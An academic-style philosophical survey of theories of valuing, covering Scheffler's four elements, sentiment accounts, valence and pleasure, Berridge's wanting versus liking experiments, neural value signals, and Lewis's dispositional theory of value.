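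Sayre-McCord and Smith suspect that Bratman's account faces a dilemma. They ask whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it is not one. Suppose a man treats his wish to gamble as a reason to spend his weekends at the casino, but believes that it is no such reason. If this is possible, then treating the wish as a reason doesn't seem to make it anything more than a wish. If it is impossible, that is probably because having the policy amounts to believing that there is a reason, and then Bratman's account still relies on the judgement he wanted to do without.

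The dilemma is a serious problem for policies that go against what a person believes, but less so for Irena's. When she chose the violin over the oboe, she believed neither that the violin gave her no reason to choose it nor that it gave her a better reason than the oboe did. After she adopted her policy, she gave the violin more weight than her beliefs required. Bratman could accept this and add that a policy counts as valuing only if the person doesn't believe its object is worthless. He would then need some evaluative belief in his account after all, though a much weaker one than Smith's.

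The policy does little to meet the first condition, because the desire supplies the motivation. If Irena no longer wishes to play, her policy of giving weight to that wish has nothing to apply to. The account is also demanding. A four-year-old boy can love his grandmother and value her company, but he is unlikely to have policies about how to treat his own desires.

### Scheffler's four elements

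If a burglar had stolen Irena's violin during her orchestra years and she had felt nothing, she would still have wanted another one and kept to her policy of practising. On Bratman's account, she would therefore still have valued playing. Scheffler would disagree because she felt nothing. Jahn and Beck quote his summary, on which valuing something involves at least four elements.

1. A belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy.
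2. A susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it.
3. A disposition to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate.
4. A disposition to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant.

Scheffler complains that the accounts of Scanlon, Smith and others leave out the second element, which he calls emotional vulnerability. He thinks only bad theory could make anyone forget it. His complaint is easiest to appreciate when a person can no longer act on what she values. If Irena had lost two fingers in an accident, she would have had no more decisions to make about playing. Her valuing would show mainly in her grief, and perhaps in the pleasure she took in her niece's first concert. Similarly, a widow who values her late husband's courage can be proud of it even though she can't promote or protect it.

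A defender of one of the simpler accounts can accept all this and reply that the emotions are effects of valuing, not part of it. Jahn and Beck give this reply on behalf of those who think valuing is an underlying state. A lawyer might spend thirty years working for prisoners' rights and train himself to stay calm whatever the courts decide. When he loses an appeal, he feels almost nothing and starts drafting the next one. He has the belief and the motivation but hardly any of the emotions, yet most people would say that he values justice. So emotional vulnerability is probably typical of valuing but not essential to it. Scheffler's wording does not clearly rule this out. He says that valuing "involves" the four elements, which, as Jahn and Beck point out, could mean either that they constitute valuing or only that they tend to accompany it.

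The first and third elements on the list may also overlap, since believing that playing is valuable may consist partly in believing that one's emotions about it are merited. Scheffler grants that someone who accepts this analysis can drop the first element. He keeps it because of a further question about whether valuing something or believing it valuable is prior. If we explain believing something valuable in terms of valuing it, then using that belief to explain valuing would be circular.

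The list helps show what has changed for Irena. She believes that playing is good. She is sad when she walks past a school where the orchestra is rehearsing, and she doesn't think the sadness is silly. But she never treats anything about her own playing as a reason. She has three of the four elements, so by Scheffler's standard she does not value playing. However, when the council proposed closing the local music service, she was furious and went to two meetings to oppose the closure. She may be right that she values something to do with the violin but wrong about what it is. She values the fact that people play it, but she no longer values playing it herself.

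Scheffler's account combines guidance, in the fourth element, with a pattern of feeling that can last for years, so it is probably strongest on organising behaviour over time. It is weakest on resembling a goal, since none of its elements involves wanting or trying to achieve anything. A person acquires goals later, when she acts on the reasons she sees. This is a minor fault, because Scanlon's friend also acquires her goals from valuing the friendship.

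His complaint also applies to the four conditions themselves. None of them is specifically about emotion. Only the fourth covers what a person feels, and someone could meet the first three without feeling anything. Someone who thinks emotion is essential to valuing will therefore regard the role as incomplete, even before asking what occupies it.

### Sentiments

A sentiment is a lasting attitude, such as love or respect, that shows itself in different emotions as circumstances change. In *The Foundations of Character* (1914), the English psychologist Alexander Shand described love as a system of emotions with one object. Someone who loves a person is happy in her company, sad when she leaves, afraid when she is in danger and angry with anyone who hurts her. A sentiment can last for decades, and for most of that time the person may feel nothing in particular.

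In a recent co-written paper, Rossi objects to identifying valuing with a first-order or second-order desire, a belief, caring, or some combination of these, and proposes that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it. Earlier affective accounts usually identified valuing with a single state, such as caring, whereas this account allows as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment.

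Lewis had considered whether valuing might be a feeling and quickly rejected the idea, because people's feelings when they value things are too diverse. The sentiment account answers this objection well, since it allows one sentiment to involve many feelings. Irena's love of playing can include delight, longing and irritation at a badly tuned piano. The account also allows for differences between sentiments, because love and respect are different ways of valuing. Irena's brother can't tell a good performance from a bad one, but he respects her playing. When they shared a flat, he kept the television off while she practised and never touched the violin.

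Allowing for several sentiments may also help with the third condition. Loving a friend gives a person goals, while respect often works more like a restriction, as when Ruth refuses to tell one lie to prevent five. If there are several ways of valuing, it isn't surprising that some values look like goals and others like limits on how a person may pursue her goals.

The account needs to say which sentiments count. Hatred is a lasting attitude that shows itself in different emotions, but a man who hates his former business partner doesn't value him. A defender would naturally reply that hatred is a way of disvaluing something and that only favourable sentiments are ways of valuing. The defender then has to explain what makes a sentiment favourable without saying that it presents its object as valuable. Otherwise the account will depend on an evaluative belief or something very like one. The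 man with the phobia raises the same problem. He dreads meeting dogs, is relieved when they have gone and is embarrassed about both, and this pattern of emotions is at least the beginning of a sentiment.

Of the conditions, guidance is the hardest for sentiments to meet. A woman may still love a former husband who emptied her savings account. She worries when she hears he is ill and is pleased when he finds work. But she thinks he doesn't deserve her love, and she gives it no weight when she decides whether to answer his letters. Scheffler's third and fourth elements imply that she doesn't value him. On the sentiment account, she values him and wishes she didn't. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either answer, but her love doesn't guide her in the way that Ruth's concern for honesty guides Ruth.

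Sentiments meet the fourth condition better than any other single state. Desires may pass, and beliefs and policies may not affect what a person feels, whereas a sentiment by its nature lasts and affects her feelings on many kinds of occasion. It usually motivates her too, since people who love something want to be near it and keep it safe. If she also treats what she loves as a source of reasons, she has most of what Scheffler describes and meets all four conditions at least loosely.

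The same state need not play the role in everyone, just as genes need not be made of DNA in every organism. The calm lawyer seems to be guided by a belief and a policy, and the four-year-old boy by love for his grandmother. If valuing had to be one kind of state, either the lawyer or the boy would not value anything, and neither conclusion is attractive.

Irena loves playing the violin and believes it is good, but for nine years neither the love nor the belief has influenced how she lives. A lack of motivation needs an explanation, and she may have a fairly good one, since she knows nobody in the city to play with. Suppose a colleague then tells her that his quartet needs a second violin and rehearses on Thursdays, ten minutes from her flat. If she buys new strings and leaves work early on Thursdays, it will be reasonable to say she valued playing all along. If she tells him she would have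 loved to and goes home to watch television, she still loves playing, but it is no longer one of the values that guide her.

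## Pleasure, pain and reward signals as candidates

If Irena goes to the quartet's rehearsal, she will probably enjoy it, and while she does, she will want to keep playing. If her chin rest starts to hurt her jaw, she will want the pain to stop. She doesn't seem to need a further desire, or an opinion about what is worthwhile, to be motivated in either case. Her enjoyment also seems good to her, and her pain bad, just because of how they feel. Pleasure and pain therefore look like the best natural candidates for the role. Animals have them, scientists can study them, and they appear to connect motivation to something very like value without reasoning.

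Philosophers call the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience its valence. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue that valence motivates people in a way that other aspects of experience don't. Seeing a red apple makes you reach for it only if you want an apple, whereas a toothache gives you a motive to get rid of it whatever else you want. They accept that other motives can outweigh valence, as when a marathon runner puts up with the pain in her legs because she wants even more to finish.

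Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, states the criterion more fully. Pleasant states motivate people to maintain, approach or repeat something, unpleasant states motivate them to end it, avoid it or withdraw, and more intense states tend to motivate more strongly. Some of these actions change the world, as when someone takes her hand off a hot pan. Others change only the experience, as when she takes an aspirin for a headache. (He finds that studies of language models have hardly tested whether anything in them motivates in this way.)

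### Value or command

Philosophers who agree that valence motivates people disagree about what it is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents how good or bad something is. He compares valence with the rough sense of number that lets people and many animals see, without counting, that one tree holds more birds than another. Similarly, a pain in a burnt hand represents the burn as bad to some degree, and a person can feel it without having the concept of badness. The goodness and badness that valence represents are adaptive. Natural selection has fixed some of the things that feel good or bad, such as food, injury and signs of other people's admiration, and learning adds more. For example, someone who is sick all night after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks.

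Barlassina and Hayward argue that valence is a command about the experience that contains it, a view they call reflexive imperativism. When scalding water burns someone's hand, one part of the experience carries the information that the hand is being burned, and another part commands less of the whole experience. A pleasant experience contains a command for more of itself. Manolo Martínez had proposed simpler commands about the body, such as a command to end the damage to the hand. Barlassina and Hayward object that mild hunger and slight itches direct people to eat or scratch without being pleasant or unpleasant. Conversely, someone miserable with depression may lie in bed all day with no urge except to stop feeling miserable. Commands about the body also don't explain why people with a decayed tooth want painkillers, which don't treat the decay.

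Painkillers seem to be a problem for evaluativists too. If a toothache only represents the cavity as bad, it should motivate a person to get the cavity treated, not to take a painkiller. Carruthers could reply, as he does about depression, that people evaluate their own states as well as the world. Nothing may seem good to a depressed man, and that fact may itself seem bad to him. Likewise, both the cavity and the toothache could seem bad to the person who has them. That would explain why people take painkillers, but it makes the motive to end the pain depend on a second evaluation, and the motive seems more immediate than that.

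Carruthers's main argument relies on theories of mental content on which a signal represents what it carries information about, if carrying that information explains why the brain uses the signal as it does. Valence carries information about what is good or bad for an organism, and choosing by valence helps animals because of this information. So valence represents value, whatever else it does. He then argues that a theory of valence needs nothing else. Suppose a woman bites into an apple and finds it nicer than she expected. Her brain raises the value it has stored for apples, and she is more likely to choose one next time. This explanation refers only to values, and adding commands doesn't improve it.

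An imperativist can accept that valence represents value and say that it also commands, much as a honeybee's dance both shows where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. The two sides would then disagree about whether representing value is enough to motivate anyone. Patrick agreed that helping the persecuted stranger was right, yet he was not moved at all to do it. Carruthers answers that the brain's decision-making systems generally select the option with the best overall valence, so a representation of value moves people indirectly, through those systems. Valence can still meet the condition of motivating by itself, because that condition rules out the help of a further desire but allows the help of a decision.

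Carruthers's other arguments are weaker. He expects commands to involve brain regions that plan actions, near the top of the frontal lobe. But neuroscientists find signals of positive valence mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. They find signals of negative valence mainly in the amygdala, the insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. This counts against imperativism only if those regions have little to do with planning action. Fine and Hayden (2021), in *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex*, propose that the entire front of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, is a hierarchy for selecting actions. Carruthers also says that if unpleasantness were a command for less of an experience, people would look away from a gruesome accident, whereas they tend to stare. But plenty of people do look away, and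 the others may be curious enough to put up with the horror, as the runner puts up with the discomfort in her legs.

The dispute affects how we explain what people are doing when they act on their values. Carruthers points out that if every decision is based on valence, and valence is a command about experience, then people decide everything to get certain experiences for themselves. When Ruth felt uneasy about hiding the crack, her unease would have been a command to feel less unease, and telling the buyer would have been a way to do that. On Carruthers's own theory, her unease represented hiding the crack as bad, which is much closer to what she cared about. Barlassina and Hayward can avoid the conclusion by denying that every decision is based on valence. The case of the calm lawyer who works for prisoners' rights gives them some reason to deny it.

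### Pain asymbolia

If unpleasantness motivates by itself, anyone who feels an unpleasant pain should have some motivation to end it, unless something interferes. Patients with pain asymbolia can seem to be counterexamples. In *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988), Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six patients whose brain damage included the insula. The patients could recognise painful stimuli as painful, but they didn't pull away, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They also didn't react to threatening gestures.

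Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001), concluded that people with asymbolia feel pain but are not in pain. Ordinary pain has a sensory part, such as a burning in the left hand, and an unpleasant part, and he thought only the sensory part remains in asymbolia. Barlassina and Hayward agree and say that the command is missing. On this reading, the patients are not an exception to the claim about valence, because their pain has no valence, and their cases show that the sensation of pain does little to motivate anyone once it is no longer unpleasant.

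In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), Colin Klein thinks that Grahek's reading doesn't explain why the patients ignore threats. A raised fist doesn't hurt, so they can't be ignoring it because of a change in how pain feels. Klein suggests that their pain is unchanged but they have stopped caring about their bodies. On his theory, pain is a command to protect part of the body, and without that care they no longer have any reason to obey it. If he is right, pain moves the rest of us only because we care about our bodies, which looks a lot like a further desire.

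David Bain's *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014) combines the two ideas. On this account, the patients no longer care about their bodies, so damage to their bodies no longer seems bad to them, and so their pain isn't unpleasant. This explains their indifference to threats and fits the reports mentioned by Barlassina and Hayward that asymbolic pain doesn't feel unpleasant. Those reports are a problem for the view that the pain is as unpleasant as ever but has lost its influence. A patient would have to call the pain agonising and sincerely add that she had no wish for it to end to refute the claim about valence.

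But the evidence is limited, because the condition is rare and nobody is sure what causes it. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues described a man who had lost most of the insula on both sides of his brain and still found pain unpleasant, so insula damage alone can't explain the condition.

In 1999, Markus Ploner and his colleagues reported what may be the opposite condition. A stroke had damaged the areas of a 57-year-old man's brain that register touch on the left side of the body. When the researchers aimed a laser at his left hand, he could not say whether the feeling was hot, cold or like a pinprick, and he would not call it even slightly painful. But he said it was clearly unpleasant, and he wanted to avoid it. Barlassina and Hayward treat this as pure unpleasantness, a command without a sensation. Carruthers replies that their quotation from the report leaves out a phrase in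 which the man located the feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. Something in a vague region of his body still seemed bad to him, as an evaluativist would expect. On either theory, the case suggests that unpleasantness can motivate someone who has lost the ordinary sensation of pain.

So valence probably does motivate by itself. It also gives people goals, since someone whose aspirin doesn't work may try an ice pack, a dark room and finally a doctor. It guides action less consistently. A man who snatches his hand off a stove isn't acting on a reason, but he is when he then holds it under the cold tap. Nobody will ask him what is undesirable about pain, whereas people would ask someone who wanted a saucer of mud what is desirable about it.

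Valence does much worse at organising behaviour over time, because pleasures and pains are episodes. Irena's delight in a slow movement ends with the rehearsal, but Ruth still values honesty when she is asleep and feeling nothing. Chronic pain can shape someone's life for decades, as the phobia of dogs did, but the sufferer would be just as pleased to be rid of it. Defining valuing a thing as being disposed to enjoy it whenever one has it doesn't help much, because a man may enjoy celebrity gossip all his life and think it a waste of time, and Ruth values honesty even though she often finds it embarrassing.

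### Wanting without liking

Pleasure is also less closely connected with pursuit than it seems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the attraction to it and to anything that signals it. He measures liking in animals by their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the cells that supply rats' forebrains with dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists had linked to pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine run to a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but their facial expressions show no extra enjoyment.

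Rats make the same facial movements even after surgeons have disconnected the upper part of the brain, so licking may not always show that a rat feels pleasure. Berridge replies that in an intact animal these reactions change as pleasure should. For example, the same sweet taste produces more licking in a hungry rat than in a full one.

His most striking experiment, published with Mike Robinson in 2013, used salt. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and the researchers then squirted water about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to retreat from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it at once and sniffed and nibbled it. They had not tasted the salt since their bodies began to need it, and the researchers gave them none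 during the test.

A memory of enjoying the salt can't explain this, because the rats had only ever found it disgusting. The rats in the earlier devaluation study, by contrast, had to taste the sugar water again before they changed the first action in their chain. Berridge concludes that the brain can recalculate how attractive a cue is by combining what the animal has learned with the present state of its body. The experiment does not quite show wanting without liking, though. Rats that lack sodium lick their lips when they taste strong salt, so these rats would have liked the salt if they had got any, even though they wanted it before they had liked it.

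A later study from Berridge's laboratory comes closer to showing that. In 2020 Shelley Warlow and her colleagues used a laser to activate cells in the amygdala whenever a rat touched a metal rod that shocked it. Many of the rats became fascinated by the rod and kept going back to touch it, although it hurt them each time.

Berridge and Terry Robinson had used the distinction since 1993 to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and to the things associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or declines. The sight of a syringe may then set off an intense craving in someone who doesn't expect to enjoy the injection and would rather not have it, like the unwilling addict. The evidence from people is less direct than that from rats, because researchers rely mostly on what people say about their cravings and pleasures.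 But the theory explains why a craving can return years after someone stops taking a drug, when they have no withdrawal symptoms left to relieve.

In *Loopy Regulations* (2019), Barlassina and Hayward describe the usual connection between pleasure and pursuit as a loop. The pleasure of a first sip of coffee motivates you to take another, which gives you more pleasure. According to Carruthers, they think the separation of liking from wanting is a problem for evaluativism. He answers that an appraisal can start an action directly, as when the sight of a bear makes someone run, and can separately produce valence, which influences action only through decisions. An animal can therefore have the impulse to act without the valence, or the valence without the impulse. The separation seems at least as awkward for imperativism. If a rat that likes sugar has a command for more, it is odd that a rat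 without dopamine still likes sugar but makes no effort to get any. Barlassina and Hayward can say that the capacity to motivate has been blocked rather than lost, but their claim becomes harder to test the more often they say this.

Wanting in Berridge's sense motivates by itself as well as anything does, but it is a poor candidate in every other way. Like Quinn's man with the radios, the rats at the metal rod are drawn to something with no sign that they see anything good in it. Their wanting also isn't much like a goal. The rats that needed salt could have searched the cage, but they nibbled a lever, even though nibbling it had never given them salt. Cravings can recur for years, but phobias can too, so recurrence alone does not make a craving a goal.

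### The signals called value

Neuroscientists who study decisions use the word "value" for something that need not involve any feeling. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose firing varied with this worth, not just with the kind of juice or the number of drops.

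On the common-currency hypothesis, the brain chooses between very different things by placing them all on one scale of this kind. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives several reasons for believing it. Activity in the ventral striatum and in part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes, and it predicts which of them people will choose. A single scale is also economical. Someone with 20 kinds of goods to compare would need 190 separate exchange rates if she stored one for each pair, but only 20 values on a common scale. And there is a well-understood way to learn those values from experience:

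new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

If a rat expects a reward of 4 from a lever and gets 10, the prediction error is the difference, 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rat's new value for the lever is 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. Many dopamine cells fire in proportion to something like this prediction error.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not represent value at all. Economists infer how much someone values something from her choices, but a number that summarises her choices need not correspond to anything in her head, just as a football team's league position doesn't correspond to anything inside its players. Finding neurons whose activity rises and falls with value isn't enough to show that the brain represents it, because a thirsty monkey also pays more attention to a larger drink, gets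 more excited about it and prepares to reach for it more quickly, and the activity could reflect any of these.

They also point out that an agent can learn to choose well without learning what its options are worth. In a method that computer scientists call policy gradients, the agent stores only a weight for each action and turns the weights into probabilities. With two levers,

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(weight of left − weight of right)).

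Suppose the weights start equal, so the rat presses each lever half the time. It presses the left one and gets a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the simplest version of the method raises the left weight by 0.1 × 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and lowers the right weight by the same amount. The rat will now press left about 73% of the time. But we can't tell from the weights how much a press is worth. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, however much is at stake.

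Sripada replies that the reward of 10 is a value on a common scale, and that it determines how far the method changes the weights. So policy gradients do use a common currency, though only during learning and not at the moment of choice. He gives a similar answer about rules of thumb. A woman looking for a flat may rule out everything more than an hour from work, then everything without a balcony, until one is left, without scoring any flat as a whole. He grants that she doesn't compare the flats by their value, but argues that people learn which rules to use from how well the rules have worked.

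This may save the hypothesis as a claim about how people come to choose as they do, but it does little to support the idea that a value signal is a state of valuing. A reward that adjusted a rat's weights last week helps explain what the rat does today, but it is no longer there to guide the rat. Experiments on whether value signals influence choice directly have given mixed results. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) conclude that in rats the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex drive learning and not choice, and Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can make simple choices without that region if they have experienced the values directly. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, defend a role for the region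 in choice. Differences between species and tasks may explain some of the conflict, and so may the breadth of the word "value". *Economic and social values in the brain* distinguishes the value a person experiences when she gets a reward, the value she anticipates, and the value that enters into her decision.

Other researchers doubt that the signals track reward. In a 2019 experiment, Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav showed people sets of four products and asked them to pick the best on some trials and the worst on others. In most earlier studies people had only picked what they liked, so the most rewarding option was always the one that best fitted the task. When people had to pick the worst, they decided faster if the products were bad. Activity in brain regions usually associated with value reflected how well the options fitted the task more than how rewarding they were.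 If the signal for a box of chocolates can go from high to low when the question changes but the person's tastes don't, the signal isn't the person's valuing of chocolates.

Some signals may be less changeable. Castegnetti and colleagues (2021) had people judge the same objects by their usefulness for different goals. They found that activity in the prefrontal cortex changed with the goal, but part of the pattern represented usefulness in the same way whatever the goal was. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) review evidence that these regions carry information about the current task as well as about value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any universal scale for comparing options. They think people can compare options only in some particular respect, which may depend on their goals or their present state.

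If the signals depend on goals, they can't explain where the goals come from. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield raise this problem in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). A computer scientist who trains a program decides what counts as a reward, but no one decides this for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals keep track of several present and desired states at once, such as how much water the body has and how much it needs, and act to reduce the difference between them. This is a good account of thirst, but for a person's other goals it doesn't explain why she desires one state and not another.

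In Sripada's description of reward learning, the candidate for value is the reward function, which specifies what counts as rewarding for an agent and how much. It is a better candidate than any passing signal because it lasts and influences much of what the agent learns to do. What it rewards also resembles what a person values for its own sake, since the agent needs no further reward for getting it. But the agent may not know what its reward function contains, and it need not treat what the function rewards as a reason when deciding what to do.

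The things that reward a person can also differ from the things she values. Suppose Ruth learned to tell the truth as a child because her parents praised her for it. If Carruthers is right, natural selection made admiration rewarding, and honesty became rewarding only because it led to admiration. Thirty years later she is honest even with buyers who don't thank her for it. Her parents' praise may explain how she came to value honesty, but she values honesty rather than praise.

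## Whether filling the role makes anything valuable

Martin keeps grudges. Since 1994 he has kept a notebook of everyone who has slighted him. Nobody pays him to do this, and he never takes revenge. He simply thinks that people who forget an insult have no self-respect. When he receives an invitation, he checks the notebook and treats an old remark about his car as a reason to decline. He tries not to let any grudge lapse, and he was ashamed the one time he laughed at a joke by someone in the notebook. His attitude moves him without a further desire, guides his decisions, gives him goals and has organised thirty years of his life. It meets the four conditions about as well as Ruth's concern for honesty does, so Martin values his grudges, but it doesn't follow that grudges are worth keeping.

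Martin's sister thinks his grudges aren't valuable, and tells him he has wasted a good part of his life on them. She knows he values them, and she could learn everything else a psychologist might discover about him and still say this. On Perry's definition, Martin's interest is enough to make the grudges valuable, but if that is all "valuable" means, she and Martin have nothing left to argue about. Someone might say more cautiously that it is good for Martin to care so steadily about something. Perhaps it is, but that would make the caring valuable and not the grudges, since he could have cared as steadily about something else.

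### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general argument against defining goodness in other terms. Eklund's *Normative Concepts* explains the argument using the proposal that "good" means "desired to be desired". If the two expressions had the same meaning, asking whether something we desire to desire is good would be as trivial as asking whether something we desire to desire is something we desire to desire. It isn't trivial, so their meanings differ. Moore thought that every such definition would fail this test, and he concluded that nobody can define the property of being good.

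The test gives the same result for the four conditions. Martin's sister can agree that his attachment meets all of them and still sensibly ask whether there is anything good about grudges.

The usual reply is that Moore's conclusion about the property doesn't follow from his point about meaning. Water is H2O, yet "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and a sailor in 1700 could know a great deal about water without suspecting that it contained hydrogen. Goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property, even if this isn't obvious to people who know what "good" means. Even a correct definition can be hard to recognise. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves for more than a century before Bolzano and Weierstrass defined continuity precisely, and a student who understands the word can still doubt their definition.

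This reply defeats Moore's argument as he stated it, but it doesn't show that value is identical to any natural property. Chemists could identify water with H2O because H2O turned out to be what falls as rain, fills lakes and quenches thirst. The four conditions describe valuing, so finding what meets them in Martin's brain would identify only his valuing of grudges. A naturalist still needs some principle that connects valuing with being valuable.

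### Lewis's definition

Lewis proposes that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He raises several questions about this definition, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes valuing to be desiring to desire, so the things that can be values are things people can desire, such as being honest or living among honest people.

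Lewis's ideal conditions are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Suppose a woman wonders whether a life of monastic silence is valuable. She has to imagine the bell at four in the morning, the same faces in the fortieth year and whatever peace comes with them, and then find out whether she wants to want such a life. Statistics about the health of monks won't help her much. Lewis appeals to imagination because he wants to reduce facts about value to facts about psychology, and how vividly someone imagines a thing is at least a psychological matter. If he had described the ideal judge as someone who makes no mistakes about value, his definition would have used the idea it was supposed to explain.

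Under the definition, Martin's sister could be right. Martin has never imagined in any detail what his life would be like without the notebook. If he did, he might no longer want to want his grudges. In that case, he values something he would not value under ideal conditions. But he might also imagine both lives as fully as anyone could and still prefer the notebook.

The result depends on who "we" are. If "we" includes every human being, one person as stubborn as Martin is enough to stop forgiveness from being a value, and there may be few values or none. If "we" means only the speaker, Martin speaks truly when he says that grudges are valuable, and his sister speaks truly when she denies it. They would not be contradicting each other, though they seem to be. Lewis takes a middle position, on which "we" are roughly the speaker and the people who are relevantly like the speaker. He could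 hope that human beings are alike enough for this to include nearly everyone, but that is a guess about psychology, and if it is wrong, his theory is a form of relativism.

Some philosophers accept this and try to explain why people keep arguing. *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (2018) combines the view that the meaning of value words depends on context with a dispositional account of the properties they stand for, to explain why some conflicts over law and value persist.

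People could also have had different dispositions. In Lewis's example, we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, but it seems absurd that they might then have been values. He can avoid this result by tying the definition to the dispositions people actually have. On that definition, if a chemical in the water made everyone admire sleaze tomorrow, sleaze would still not be a value, because we are not now disposed to value it. Lewis thought that this device mainly makes the worry harder to express. The people who had drunk the water could tie the definition to their own dispositions and say the same about what we value. He admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different dispositions would have meant different values.

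Lewis allowed that ordinary thought about value may include a demand that nothing can meet, as Mackie believed. If so, then strictly speaking there are no values. But Lewis thought we could still speak loosely and give the name to whatever comes closest to deserving it, which is what we are disposed to value. The detective's story raised the same problem of how close the fit must be. He thought people's reactions to this problem were largely a matter of temperament.

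In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) quotes Lewis's description of his own view as "subjectivism with bells and whistles" and raises another difficulty for it. If what is good depends on a person's attitudes, it is easy to see why she is motivated to pursue what she correctly judges to be good, but less clear why she would obey a restriction that sometimes stops her from producing more of it. Lewis rejected the view that people should always bring about as much good as they can, and thought that morality also involves honour, loyalty and particular affections. So he needs to explain why Ruth won't tell one lie to prevent five. Perhaps being honest herself is one of the things Ruth would want to want, but Nolan is right that a theory about which outcomes have value doesn't explain her refusal by itself.

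### Johnston's alternative

Mark Johnston, the third contributor to the 1989 symposium, thought that full imaginative acquaintance wasn't enough. He proposed instead that something is a value if and only if substantive reason supports valuing it. Unlike instrumental reason, which concerns only how to achieve the ends one has, substantive reason concerns which ends are worth having. If Martin still prefers the notebook after imagining everything, Johnston can ask whether there is good reason to prefer it, while Lewis can ask only how many other people would prefer it too.

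This describes the argument between Martin and his sister much better. She might say that most of the remarks in the notebook were thoughtless, that half the people who made them have since been kind to him, and that two are dead. These are reasons, and she won't withdraw them if she learns that Martin's preference is stable. Johnston still ties value to human beings, because he explains it by reasons for a human response. But the word "reason" in his definition is normative, and he doesn't replace it with a description of anyone's psychology. His account therefore closes the gap between valuing and being valuable by giving up the purely psychological definition that made Lewis's account attractive to a naturalist.

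In *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, Lillehammer argues that ordinary ethical thought requires even more. He criticises the view that two claims are conceptual truths: that people have reasons to act in some ways and not others, and that no normative reality exists independently of our responses. Common sense, he says, assumes that such a reality does exist. If he is right, a theory like Lewis's isn't an account of what people mean, though it may still be the best account of what there is.

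### Criticising desires and relying on them

People use the idea of value to assess what they care about. A cellist who has given ten years to a quartet may ask whether it has been worth it, and she wants an answer that could count against her devotion. But according to Svavarsdóttir, the standard way to find out whether something is valuable for its own sake is to understand what it is like and see whether one responds with feeling and motivation. The response can be vicarious, as when someone reading a novel briefly understands what the hero sees in the sea. So the cellist seems to be testing her responses against other responses of the same kind. Like the man in Wittgenstein's example who buys a second copy of the morning paper to check the first, she may not have an independent test.

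Svavarsdóttir asks how it could make sense to use the concept of value in both ways. She thinks a theory of the concept must fit both uses, and that a dispositional theory fits them surprisingly well.

The theory fits the method because its inventors designed it to. It holds that to have value is just to evoke the relevant response in people who are as clear about the thing as they can be. A later paper by Johnston gives independent support to the idea that responses are a source of knowledge about value. He argues that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways of being beautiful, charming or horrific is ignorant of those values. He adds that she doesn't have to be moved every time, and may sometimes judge a thing coolly and well.

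The drawback of this fit is that the theory rules out the possibility that something is valuable even though we would never be disposed to value it. Lewis counts this as an advantage. He says that we ignore this possibility when we investigate what is valuable, and that his theory explains why, since it implies that there is no such possibility. He challenges his opponents to describe a specific possible exception in detail. Svavarsdóttir replies with an example from theology. A believer might hold that complete submission to God is supremely valuable, but that human nature is so corrupt that no amount of clear thinking would make people care about it. The believer may well be wrong, but he doesn't seem to be misusing the word "valuable".

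She concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended his definition as an account of our ordinary concept, though someone might recommend it as a reform. *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* discusses a similar proposal, in which people would reinterpret claims about reasons that seem independent of their responses as claims that depend on those responses. Defending a reform, unlike defending an analysis, requires showing that the new concept would serve the purposes for which people need the old one, including criticism.

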